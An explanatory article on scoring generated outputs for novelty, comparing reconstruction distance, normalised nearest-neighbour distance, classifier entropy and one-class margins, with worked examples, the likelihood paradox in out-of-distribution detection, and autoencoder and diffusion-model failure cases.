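# Novelty scores for generative models: reconstruction distance, nearest-neighbour distance, classifier entropy and one-class margin

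## What does it mean to score a generated output for novelty?

A generative model is a program that learns from examples, called its training data, and then produces new items of the same sort, such as images, poems or molecules. All but a few of its outputs resemble these examples. A novelty score is a number given to a single output. It should rise (or, for some scores, fall) as the output departs from the training data. Four scores are common in work on generated images. They measure how badly a network reconstructs the output, how far the output lies from the nearest training examples, how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the known categories, and which side of a boundary around the training data the output falls on.

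### Why training works against departures

In *Digits that are not*, Kazakçı, Cherti and Kégl (2016) describe the statistical goal of a generative model as sampling from a fixed but unknown probability distribution, given only a finite set of examples. Because copying the examples would be trivial, the practical aim is to generate samples that are absent from the set but look like the same type of object. For example, a model trained on handwritten digits should produce a 7 that differs from every 7 in its training set.

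Many models pursue this aim by maximum likelihood, as described in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018). The model assigns a density to every possible image, and training adjusts its parameters to maximise the average log density of the training examples. This amounts to reducing the mismatch between the model's distribution and that of the data. The total density is fixed at one, so placing more on meaningless squiggles leaves less for the digits. But this penalty is indirect, because training checks the density only at the examples, and the model can still assign some density to unwanted images.

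The conflict is clearest in diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, work out what happens when such a model meets its training objective perfectly on a finite set of images. Each step moves the noisy picture towards a weighted average of the training images, where each image's weight is the probability that the picture is a noisy version of it. As the picture gets closer to one training image, that image's weight grows, and the process ends on a copy of it. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) also concludes that any originality in a diffusion model comes from a failure to optimise the objective fully.

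Real convolutional networks work out each pixel from a small neighbourhood around it, so different parts of the picture drift towards patches of different training images. The result is a mosaic that doesn't appear in the data. Kamb and Ganguli's formula for this process predicted the outputs of trained networks with a median r² (where 1 is perfect agreement) between 0.94 and 0.96 on four image sets.

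Models also learn common features before rare ones. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar. The models first memorised strings made of common pieces. A model stopped partway through training overproduced those pieces, which leaves a smaller share of its output for unusual ones.

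### Errors to remove, or designs to find

Researchers call outputs that clearly do not belong to the domain spurious samples, and anyone who wants faithful images treats them as failures. Das, Quanz and colleagues (2020) remark in *Toward a Neuro-Inspired Creative Decoder* that generative models discourage out-of-distribution output, partly to limit spurious samples. Output is out-of-distribution if it looks as if it came from a different source than the training data, and in-domain if it could have come from the same source. People who want faithful images can use a novelty score to filter out errors, while people looking for a new design can use the same score to pick out candidates from many familiar images.

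For the second purpose, Kazakçı and colleagues wanted images that could be digits "in another imaginary culture" but belong to none of the ten known types. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short vector, called the latent code, and rebuilds the input from it. Given a handwritten 5, it should return nearly the same 5. In the networks that Das and colleagues later used, for example, the latent code represented the 784 pixels of a digit with 50 numbers.

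In the 2016 experiment, Kazakçı and colleagues trained the autoencoder on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They then gave it random pixels, fed its reconstruction back in, and repeated this until the image stopped changing. Many of the resulting symbols had pen-like strokes but matched no digit. A clustering algorithm grouped the symbols by shape, and the researchers proposed these groups as new types.

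Two years later the same three researchers tested whether a model could eliminate its spurious samples without losing anything else. Kégl, Cherti and Kazakçı (2018), in *Spurious samples in deep generative models*, trained 187 autoencoders on MNIST and measured what share of unseen digits, and of about 92,000 handwritten mathematical symbols, each could reconstruct. The first model to reconstruct 99.5% of the digits also reconstructed about 30% of the symbols. The first to fail to reconstruct 95% of the symbols reconstructed only about 60% of the digits. The best compromise reconstructed 95% of the digits and about 10% of the symbols. These figures depend on the error threshold the researchers chose, and one family of autoencoders is a narrow sample, as they acknowledge. But if the trade-off appears even on digits, it probably applies to richer images too.

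Researchers usually interpret such results using the data manifold, the thin region of the space of possible inputs that real data lie on or near. Tilting an image of a 7 by a degree moves it a short way along the manifold, while scrambling its pixels moves it off. Kégl and colleagues treat the set of images an autoencoder can reconstruct as the manifold it represents. In their experiment, an autoencoder that could reconstruct nearly every digit could also reconstruct many images that weren't digits.

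### The four scores

Das and colleagues used the four scores together to judge images from a variational autoencoder (VAE) after deliberately disturbing its decoder. A VAE is an autoencoder whose training also keeps the latent codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution. It can then generate new samples, such as a new handwritten-style 3, by decoding random codes drawn from that distribution.

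- Reconstruction distance (D_r) is the distance between an output and the closest version of it that a trained autoencoder can produce. A high value points to novelty, on the reasoning that a network with a narrow code can rebuild only the sort of thing it trained on.
- The normalised nearest-neighbour score (kNS) is the distance from an output to its k-th nearest training example, divided by that example's own distance to its k-th neighbour. A high value points to novelty, and a value near 1 means that the output is about as far from the data as neighbouring data points are from one another.
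- Classifier entropy (ICE) starts from classifier probabilities, the shares that a classifier trained on the known classes gives to each of them, such as 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "9" on an ambiguous scrawl. It measures their spread in bits, from 0 when one class takes everything, through 0.97 for the scrawl, to 3.32 when all ten digits share equally, and users read a high value as novel.
- The one-class margin is the signed value of an output relative to a boundary drawn around the training data alone, with no examples of anything else. Here a low value points to novelty.

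Two statistics help judge such scores. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random novel item above a random ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.9 means that a random novel symbol ranks above a random ordinary digit nine times in ten, while 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rank correlation measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the same items, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Because the one-class margin falls as novelty rises, its agreement with the other scores appears as a negative correlation unless its sign is flipped first.

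### The families of novelty detection, and the trouble with likelihood

*How to detect novelty in textual data streams?* (2019) summarises a common taxonomy that divides novelty detection into five families. Probabilistic methods estimate the density of normal data, and distance-based methods use nearest neighbours or clusters. Reconstruction-based methods fit a model to the training data and treat a large error as a sign of novelty. Domain-based methods draw a boundary between normal and abnormal data. Information-theoretic methods assume that novel items noticeably change the information content of a dataset.

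Reconstruction distance, kNS and the one-class margin each fit clearly into this scheme, but classifier entropy does not quite fit. Its formula comes from information theory, yet it measures how uncertain one classifier is about the label of one image, rather than a change in a dataset or the probability of the image itself.

None of these four scores comes from the probabilistic family. Likelihood seems the natural candidate, but it can be higher for unfamiliar data than for data like the training set, even though a model trained to give high density to its data ought to give low density to everything else. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this with Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from a set called SVHN. Measured in bits per dimension, where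 lower means more likely, unseen CIFAR-10 images scored 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood, at 1.833 against 2.958 for clothing. VAEs and a third type of model behaved the same way. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that this difficulty would remain even with a perfect density model. Density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Stretching the space around a point lowers its density and squeezing the space raises it, though the point still represents the same object. Under weak assumptions, some reversible change of coordinates makes the density equal everywhere, so likelihood can no longer rank the points.

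Another problem, raised in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), is that likelihood alone cannot show whether an item came from a different source. That requires comparing the item's density under the training source with its density under the other source, and likelihood supplies only the first. Suppose ordinary data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A point at −3 is unusual because its density under the first curve is low, but its density under the second is about 3,000 times lower still, so it is almost certainly not foreign.

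Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, still describe likelihoods as notoriously unreliable for out-of-distribution detection, and instead test whether an input looks like typical noise after the model maps it back to noise. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, corrects the ordering of likelihoods by disturbing inputs more strongly the less they resemble stored training examples. The most important qualification is the finding by Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, that likelihood can match leading methods when computed on the features of a pretrained network instead of on raw pixels.

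Distance, like likelihood, depends on how the data are represented. An image's nearest neighbour in pixel space may not be its nearest neighbour in latent space, so scoring novelty by distance instead of likelihood still requires choosing a representation.

### What a high score may reflect

When a score flags an image from a model trained on digits, the image may show a new kind of object, such as a well-formed symbol that is not one of the ten digits. Li and colleagues call the arrival of unseen classes a semantic shift. New kinds are hard to collect for testing, so *Out-of-Class Novelty Generation* keeps some known classes out of training and uses them as stand-ins.

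The image may instead be a rare example of a known kind, such as a 7 with a crossbar and a flourish at the foot. It comes from the same distribution as every other 7, but from a sparse part of it. Rare and foreign examples are hard to tell apart in practice. The autoencoders of Kégl and colleagues that rejected nearly all the symbols also lost the digits in unusual handwriting.

A blurred image of a 7 still shows a 7. Li and colleagues class this kind of corruption as covariate shift, a change in the input that preserves the label, and they point out that people often want a system to handle such images rather than flag them.

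Kazakçı and colleagues showed how easily a search for novelty drifts into noise, which has no label to preserve. When they mixed and mutated MNIST digits pixel by pixel, the images soon became unrecognisable. The same operations on the learned codes gave cleaner, more coherent forms, a few of which looked like new symbols. Both batches had moved away from MNIST, so a search that rewards distance alone would not favour the cleaner forms.

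### Novelty is not value, and it is not variety

Even a coherent new symbol may be of no use to anyone. In *DeepCreativity*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2022) build on the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition of creativity, which requires ideas or artifacts to be new, surprising and valuable, and they measure the three separately. Their novelty measure is closely related to classifier entropy. It is 1 when a style classifier gives every style the same probability and 0 when it gives one style all the probability. For value they use a network trained to tell real works from generated ones, so a work counts as valuable when it resembles accepted works. The two measures can easily conflict. Kazakçı and colleagues had already made the more general point that if people can readily tell what an object is worth, it may not be very new.

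*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) measures how far novelty and creativity diverge in text. It compares 8,618 annotations by expert writers with n-gram novelty, which is high when a text contains word sequences absent from a reference collection. N-gram novelty rose with judged creativity, but about 91% of the expressions in its top quarter were not judged creative by the experts. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) addresses the same problem by taking the harmonic mean of originality and quality, so a text weak in either scores low overall. Images may behave differently from text, but none of the four scores measures value either.

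Variety is a property of a whole set of outputs. A model that draws all ten digits in many handwriting styles produces variety but nothing new. Novel outputs can also lack variety, for example when a model draws one strange symbol ten thousand times. The best-known measure of variety is objectness, also called the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier is confident about each output and the outputs cover many classes. Kégl and colleagues note that it detects missing classes but not a lack of variety within a class, and that it may penalise unusual examples because classifiers do better on typical ones. Objectness and classifier entropy use the same probabilities but reward opposite things. If the classifier's probabilities for an image are spread across ten digits, the image lowers objectness and raises classifier entropy.

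## What does a large reconstruction distance show?

A large reconstruction distance shows that the particular decoder used cannot produce anything close to the image, often because the image is unfamiliar. But a crowded image of a familiar kind can also score high, and many unfamiliar images score low. The low scores are the worse problem for someone looking for new designs, because the search will miss those images.

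### Two ways to compute it

Das and colleagues define the score as

D_r(x) = min over z of ‖x − G(z)‖

where x is the image, z is a latent code and G(z) is the picture the decoder makes from that code. The double bars stand for straight-line distance, with each pixel as one coordinate. To compute D_r, one has to search the codes for the one whose picture comes closest to x. That takes many runs of the decoder for each image, and the search can stop at a code that is only better than its neighbours.

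Most researchers use a version that takes less computation. They encode x once, decode the result, and measure its distance from x. This one-pass error can be larger than D_r but never smaller, because the full search includes the encoder's code. Suppose the training data are points in a plane with two equal coordinates, and the decoder turns a single number z into the point (z, z). An encoder that copies only the first coordinate rebuilds all of the training data perfectly. Given (3, 1), it leads to (3, 3), at a distance of 2, while the closest point the decoder can produce is (2, 2), at a distance of 1.41. Training does not correct this, because all the training points lie on the diagonal. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, make the general point that the two versions agree only if the network sends every input to the nearest output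 it can produce.

An image with a one-pass error of zero therefore also has a D_r of zero, so the exact D_r misses any novel image that the one-pass error scores as zero. Any image that comes straight out of the decoder also has a D_r of zero, however strange it looks, so an exact D_r cannot flag anything a VAE generates if the same VAE does the scoring. It can flag the outputs of a disturbed decoder, which is how Das and colleagues used it. They still report an average D_r of 1.45 for digits from the undisturbed decoder, so they probably used the encoder's code or an incomplete search.

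### Why a narrow code should help

The argument for using reconstruction distance as a novelty score depends on the bottleneck. If a decoder turns 50 numbers into 784 pixels, its possible outputs form a surface of at most 50 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, and almost every possible picture lies off that surface. Training bends the surface so that it passes close to the digits. Reconstruction distance should therefore be small for digits and large for anything else.

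*Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) reconstructed 6,522 spectra with each of ten autoencoders and flagged as anomalous those with large errors across several of the ten. Using several networks reduces the effect of any one network's quirks.

The step from "almost every possible picture" to "anything else" is weak, because almost every possible picture is noise. Letters, symbols and invented digits are a tiny, highly structured share of the rest, and nothing in the training keeps the surface away from them.

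### Zero error far from the data

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, begin with principal component analysis, a method that finds the few directions along which data vary most and describes each point by its position along them. Let V be the matrix whose columns are these directions. A point x, written as a row after subtracting the average of the data, has the code xV and the reconstruction xVVᵀ. Any combination of these directions can be written as a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of numbers, and its reconstruction is cVᵀVVᵀ. The directions are perpendicular and have length one, so VᵀV is the identity matrix and the reconstruction is cVᵀ, which is a itself. The error is therefore zero, however large the numbers in c are.

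A linear autoencoder, whose layers only multiply and add, has the same flaw. At its best solution, the encoder is VC and the decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ, for some invertible matrix C. Their product is again VVᵀ, because C and C⁻¹ cancel.

For example, suppose the training points lie on the diagonal of a plane, from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), so there is one direction to learn, (1, 1)/√2. The point (100, 100) gets the code 200/√2, or about 141.4, and multiplying the direction by this code gives back (100, 100). Its error is zero, although the nearest training point is 140 units away. The point (1, 0) gets the code 0.71 and comes back as (0.5, 0.5), an error of 0.71. The score therefore ranks a point close to the data as more novel than one far away. An exact search over codes would give the same two errors, because each reconstruction is already the nearest point on the line.

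Practical networks are not linear, but many use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. On the diagonal data, the simplest ReLU network learns the same direction, plus an offset that keeps its unit on for every training point. The unit is still on at (100, 100), so the error is again zero. Bouman and Heskes suspect that larger networks behave similarly, because no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, which makes the network linear there.

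To test this, they trained small networks with a one-number code on synthetic two-column tables. Each table held 100 points from a single cluster, 100 from each of two clusters, or 100 from a noisy parabola. With ReLU units, regions of near-perfect reconstruction extended well outside the single cluster and the parabola. For the single cluster, the error in this outer region was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. With two clusters, a region of near-perfect reconstruction lay between them. Sigmoid units, which level off at high and low inputs, removed the outer region for the single cluster. With two clusters, they still left a strip in the middle where the error was lower than for many training points.

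For images, the researchers trained a convolutional autoencoder (one that processes small patches of a picture) on the digits 4, 5 and 7, encoding each picture as two numbers. They decoded a grid of these codes into pictures and passed each picture through the network again. One picture had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. That picture shared some features with the training digits but was clearly not a 4, 5 or 7. A second network, trained on 0 and 1, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for every training digit. Another low-error region contained unusual diagonal 1s, which most people would accept as digits.

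These errors were computed in one pass. The decoder produced every picture in the grid, so the exact D_r of each is zero, even for those that the one-pass version would have caught. A more exact calculation would therefore miss more of these pictures.

The failures were also hard to predict. They depended on the choice of digits and on the random starting weights, and some low-error regions vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Someone with only ordinary examples to test on can't be sure which kind of network they have.

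### How common the failures are

Bouman and Heskes searched for images that would defeat the score, so their results show that such images exist, but not how often they occur. Yamaç and colleagues reran the test on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with the other seven digits as the novel items. The AUROC was 0.866, so the score was still useful. Widening the code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC to 0.893, the opposite of what one would expect from the bottleneck argument.

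The rerun missed some digits more often than others. Reconstruction distance was large for an 8 but small for a 1, which the researchers explain by saying that a 1 lies within the space spanned by the known digits even though it is not one of them. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar reason for images in general: an unfamiliar object may share local parts such as edges with the training data, and a strong decoder can put them together. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021), an autoencoder trained only on MNIST digits also rebuilt blank images, fragments of digits and characters from other alphabets. It failed to rebuild a picture of a shirt, so it was not simply copying its input.

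Reconstruction distance did worse in a test from particle physics. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, trained autoencoders on eight measurements of particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The ordinary jets came from simulated top-quark events and the novel ones from a hypothetical process involving dark matter. AUROC was close to 0.5. Shrinking the code from six numbers to five, four, three or two made no real difference. The score worked better early in training and got worse as the network continued to reduce its error on the ordinary jets, which is what it was trained to do.

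### Can a model rebuild the digits and nothing else?

Kégl and colleagues measured the extent of the problem using 187 convolutional autoencoders. These had one to six layers in both the encoder and the decoder, and 2 to 128 feature maps in the code. They also varied how many maps could be active at once and how much noise they added to the training digits. They counted an image as rebuilt if the differences between its pixels and those of the reconstruction added up to less than 50, or about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

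A model's in-class rate is the share of digits it rebuilt, and its out-of-class rate is the share of mathematical symbols from 343 classes that it rebuilt. Its score is the in-class rate minus the out-of-class rate, so a perfect model would score 1.

| Model | Digits rebuilt | Symbols rebuilt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to rebuild 99.5% of digits | 99.5% | about 30% | about 0.70 |
| Best compromise | 95% | about 10% | 0.85 |
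| First to reject 95% of symbols | about 60% | 5% | about 0.55 |

Some mathematical symbols look like digits, which could have inflated the middle column. To check, Kégl and colleagues trained a classifier to tell symbols from digits, and it was wrong only 0.2% of the time. They also ran it on the reconstructions, in case the autoencoders had been turning symbols into digits. It classified a larger share of these as digits, but still a small minority.

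Even the best compromise would be a weak filter if novel outputs are rare. Suppose that one output in a hundred is a new symbol and that these rates carry over. Out of 10,000 outputs, the filter would flag about 90 of the 100 new symbols and about 495 of the 9,900 ordinary digits, so about one flagged image in six or seven would be new.

Kégl and colleagues also compared their difference with objectness, which relies on a digit classifier. The two measures agreed on which models were bad but not on which were good. The researchers tentatively suggest that the classifier confidently labels some symbols as digits, so a model can produce many symbols without losing objectness. Which models count as good also depends on the purpose. When the researchers started the models from random pixels, those that rebuilt few symbols produced almost nothing but digits, with less variety than MNIST, while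 those that rebuilt many produced mostly new symbols. Someone who wants new symbols would choose a model from the second group as a generator, but not as the judge.

### Ordinary images with high scores

The opposite error occurs when a network cannot reproduce the detail in the kind of data it was trained on. Yamaç and colleagues argue that if the code is too small, the network keeps the features that all the known kinds share and drops those specific to one kind, so it reconstructs ordinary examples poorly.

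They also tested whether networks trained on sharp photographs could detect blurred ones. They measured reconstruction quality in decibels, where a higher figure means a smaller error. Their VAE scored 27.59 on the sharp photographs and 37.01 on the most heavily blurred ones, a squared error nearly nine times smaller. A VAE tends to keep the broad shapes of an image and lose the fine texture, and blurring has already removed that texture. The average AUROC over seven blur settings was 0.133, so a sharp photograph usually received a higher novelty score than a blurred one. A plain autoencoder in the same test rebuilt both kinds almost perfectly, at about 63 decibels each, and its AUROC was 0.568.

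A milder form of this occurs with galaxy images. In an exercise in the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), the largest error is about ten times the median. The reconstructions with the largest errors blur or miss the fainter sources, so a high score may reflect a crowded frame as much as a strange galaxy.

Detail and unfamiliarity both raise the reconstruction error, so its size has no fixed meaning, and an image with twice the error is not necessarily twice as likely to be new. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, warns against reading the error as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal.

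### Remedies

Some remedies limit what the decoder can receive. Gong and colleagues added a memory, a table of typical codes that the network learns during training (100 for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10). The network compares the encoder's output with every stored code, gives more weight to similar codes, sets small weights to zero, and passes only the weighted average of the stored codes to the decoder. The reconstruction of an unfamiliar object should then look like something familiar, which makes the error large.

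Bouman and Heskes object that the memory severely reduces the network's ability to rebuild anything and makes it harder to train. That would worsen the opposite error, in which the network may rebuild a 7 without its flourish. The gain can also be small. In the CIFAR-10 comparison that Yamaç and colleagues report, which treats one class at a time as ordinary, the memory network has an average AUROC of 0.585, compared with 0.583 for a VAE.

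Other researchers look at the code as well as the error. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) describes an earlier method that learns the codes together with a model of their density, to catch items that the network rebuilds well but whose codes are rare. On the diagonal, this would catch (100, 100), because its code is 141.4 and the training codes all lie between −1.41 and 1.41. The density alone would miss (1, −1), whose code of 0 is in the middle of the training codes, but its reconstruction error is 1.41. It makes sense to use both, because the error measures departure from the line and the density measures departure along it.

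For images, though, an unfamiliar picture can pass both tests. Bouman and Heskes note that many different pictures share a code and that anomalies can have codes close to those of ordinary data. Their blend of 0 and 1 had a code on the border between the two classes. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses the autoencoder mainly to learn features, because reconstruction error alone doesn't define a coherent boundary between normal and abnormal data. A one-class classifier guides that learning.

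The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues deals with the cause more directly. An ordinary autoencoder pays nothing for rebuilding unfamiliar images. The researchers therefore turn the error into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−error(x)/T) / Ω

Here T is a constant, and Ω is the number that makes the total probability one. If the network rebuilds a strange image well, that image takes up probability that the training data could have had. In each round of training, a sampling procedure looks for images that the network currently rebuilds well. The update then raises the error on those images and lowers it on the training data. Once the two groups have the same distribution, these two effects cancel.

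In such a model, a higher reconstruction error always means a lower likelihood, so the two scores rank images identically. Reconstruction error therefore has the problem that Le Lan and Dinh raised about densities, which change with the coordinates. Yoon and colleagues partly avoid this by focusing on images to which the true data distribution gives no probability, since no reversible change of coordinates can alter that.

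The more practical objection is that the training is unstable. When the CMS Collaboration tried the method on jets, the errors on the data and on the sampled points both grew without limit. A modified objective stopped this, but later in training the network again began to reconstruct unfamiliar jets well. The two errors showed no sign of this, so the physicists could detect it only by testing on the novel jets, which would not be available in a real search.

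To solve this, they trained on the Wasserstein distance between the data and the sampled points, which is roughly the work needed to move one cloud of points onto the other. Training became stable, detection was at least as good as with the earlier versions, and the network no longer needed a bottleneck. But calculating the distance took about 90% of the computing time for each batch, and training could be ten times slower. Comparing clouds of points is also likely to be harder for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels each, than for their jets, which had eight measurements each.

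Yamaç and colleagues avoid the sampling by disturbing ordinary examples and training the network to return something close to the clean version and at a set distance from the disturbed one. They combined this method with some further constraints and a second autoencoder that works on the codes of the first. This raised the AUROC on 4, 5 and 7 to 0.929, from 0.893 with the wider network. Their guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of the disturbances used in training, so the method is better suited to a factory that knows what its defects look like than to a search for designs that nobody has thought of.

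### Scoring with diffusion models

A diffusion model can reconstruct an image without a bottleneck. One adds noise to the image, uses the model to remove it, and measures the distance between the result and the original, usually averaging over several noise levels. The noise serves the same purpose as a bottleneck, because it destroys detail that the model has to fill in from what it learned.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show that this score can rank foreign images as less novel than ordinary ones even if the model removes noise as well as possible. They take the average error on foreign images minus that on ordinary ones, and split this difference into two parts. One part measures the mismatch between the two sources and is never negative. The other compares how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, and it is negative when the foreign ones are easier. If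 it is negative enough to outweigh the first part, the foreign images get lower errors on average.

Their example uses ordinary data on two parallel sheets and foreign data halfway between them. In one dimension, the ordinary points are at −1 and 1 and the foreign point is at 0. Heavy noise makes the two ordinary points indistinguishable, so the model reconstructs every input close to 0. The ordinary points then have errors near 1 and the foreign point has almost none. Under light noise, the model moves each input to the nearer of −1 and 1, so the foreign point has the larger error, as it should.

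The researchers compared methods on twelve pairs of image sets. DDPM-OOD (2023) relies on diffusion reconstruction. Their own method, DUO, adds a measure of how much the network's internal features change when the input changes slightly. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but of other kinds of object, and CelebA contains photographs of faces. Some of the AUROCs are below.

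| Training images | Unfamiliar images | DDPM-OOD | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.544 |
| Average of all twelve pairs | | 0.817 | 0.897 |

Reconstruction distance separates the datasets well in the first row, where Glow gave higher likelihoods to the unfamiliar images. It does badly at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, whichever one the model was trained on. These two pairings most resemble a search for novelty, because the images are of the same general kind and only the objects are new. One possible reason for the poor results is that convolutional diffusion models assemble images from local patches, as Kamb and Ganguli found, so a new object made of familiar patches should be easy to reconstruct.

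The amount of noise is also a compromise, because too much loses the structure of the input and too little leaves the abnormal part in place. *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as a key difficulty. Its method skips the reconstruction and maps the abnormal regions in one pass. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes other methods that work from the noising process instead. Speed is one attraction of such alternatives. In the timings by Javid and colleagues, DDPM-OOD needed 350 runs of the network and 3.62 seconds per image, while DUO, which still reconstructs, took 0.28 seconds.

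All of these tests use real photographs as the unfamiliar images, whereas a novelty score for a generative model is applied to generated ones. *FIND* (2026), which is about telling the two apart, reports that diffusion models reconstruct real images with a larger error than diffusion-generated ones, though the difference is not prominent. A threshold set on real training images could therefore be too high for generated outputs and miss some novel ones. Setting it on outputs that people have already judged to be ordinary would be safer.

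## What does a normalised nearest-neighbour distance measure?

The normalised nearest-neighbour score (kNS) measures how far an output lies from the training data, in units of the spacing between the training examples near it. An output can score high because it is far from all the training examples, or because the ones nearest to it are very close together. The score also depends on whether distance is measured between pixels, latent codes or the features of another network.

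### Computing the score

Das and colleagues define it as

kNS(x) = d(x, kNN(x)) / d(kNN(x), kNN(kNN(x)))

where d is a distance and kNN(x) is the k-th nearest training example to x. With k = 1, the lower distance runs from the output's nearest training example to that example's own nearest neighbour among the other training examples. Das and colleagues used k = 1 and k = 5. For k above 1 they describe d as an expected distance, which probably means an average over the k nearest neighbours.

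Suppose the training examples are points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 20, 24 and 28. An output at 5 is 2 units from its nearest example, at 3. That example's nearest neighbour is 1 unit away, so the output's score is 2/1 = 2. An output at 18 is also 2 units from its nearest example, at 20, but that example's nearest neighbour is 4 units away, so the output's score is 2/4 = 0.5.

The division corrects for uneven spacing. If the handwritten 1s in a training set are nearly identical and the 8s vary a lot, plain distance will flag many ordinary 8s before it flags a strange 1. Dividing by the local spacing puts the distances for both digits on the same scale.

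But the division also hides how far an output is from the training data. If the training set also contained a stray example at 1,000, such as a corrupted scan, that example's nearest neighbour would be the one at 28, which is 972 units away. An output at 700 would be 300 units from the nearest training example, yet it would score only 300/972, or about 0.31. A single bad image can therefore lead to low novelty scores for outputs in a large empty region.

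A cut-off at a score of 1 would flag a third to a half of ordinary outputs as novel, so 1 isn't a natural boundary between the two. A fresh sample from the same source as the training data scores below 1 only if it is closer to its nearest training example than any other training example is. For points scattered at random along a line, this happens about two-thirds of the time, and in many dimensions it happens closer to half the time.

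### Near-duplicates

The score becomes unstable when the training set contains near-duplicate images. If a second example is added at 3.001, next to the one at 3, the output at 5 is 1.999 units from its nearest example, whose own nearest neighbour is 0.001 away, so its score jumps from 2 to 1,999. An output at 3.002 is nearly a copy, but it scores 0.001/0.001 = 1 and looks ordinary. If the two examples are identical, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

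*LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) suggests counting only neighbours at different coordinates to avoid the same problem in a related score. That removes exact duplicates but not the same photograph saved twice with different compression. A larger k helps with both, because the denominator gets close to zero only when k + 1 examples are nearly identical. Removing near-duplicates from the training set first is safer, since popular images may appear dozens of times.

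### Where the ratio comes from

Das and colleagues took the score from *An experimental evaluation of novelty detection methods* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2014), which compared four widely used detectors of different types on ten benchmark datasets. The k-nearest-neighbour method was competitive overall, judged by AUROC.

Khan and Ahmad (2016), in *Relationship between Variants of One-Class Nearest Neighbours and Creating their Accurate Ensembles*, trace the idea further back, to a method by David Tax called nearest neighbour description. It computes the ratio with k = 1 and accepts an item as familiar if the ratio is below a threshold, often 1. Later researchers averaged over several neighbours of the item, several neighbours of its neighbour, or both. They applied these variants to tasks such as recognising vehicles from the front and checking who wrote a document.

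Khan and Ahmad argue that many of the variants have much the same effect as changing the threshold. An example's average distance to its K nearest neighbours is at least as large as its distance to the nearest one, so averaging enlarges the denominator and fewer items exceed the threshold. But the denominator grows by different amounts for different examples, which can change how the items rank as well as how many are flagged.

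Breunig and colleagues introduced a closely related score, the local outlier factor. They motivate it with a dataset of 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a dense cluster, and two outliers. One outlier lies just outside the dense cluster, closer to it than points in the loose cluster usually are to each other. Any fixed distance threshold low enough to flag this outlier also flags every point in the loose cluster, so a point's distance has to be compared with the spacing of the points near it.

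The local outlier factor takes three steps:

reach(p, o) = the larger of d(p, o) and the distance from o to its k-th neighbour

density(p) = 1 / (average of reach(p, o) over the k nearest neighbours o of p)

LOF(p) = average of density(o) / density(p) over the same neighbours

With k = 1, the output at 5 gets a LOF of 2, the same as its kNS. The output at 18 gets 1 instead of 0.5, because reach cannot fall below the local spacing of 4. An exact copy of the example at 20 also gets 1, while its kNS is 0, so LOF cannot detect copying. The floor on reach also makes LOF steadier, and Breunig and colleagues prove that LOF stays near 1 deep inside a cluster with fairly even spacing.

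### The number of neighbours and the size of the training set

With k = 1, the score depends on only two training examples, so one unusual image can change it a lot. A larger k reduces this noise but can distort the score when a kind of object has few examples. On the line, an output at 34 is 6 units from the example at 28 and scores 6/4 = 1.5 with k = 1. With k = 3, the output's third-nearest example is at 20, which is 14 units away. That example's own third-nearest neighbour is in the other group, at 3, which is 17 units away, so the score falls to 14/17, or 0.82. If a training set has rare kinds, k should be smaller than the number of examples of the rarest kind that matters.

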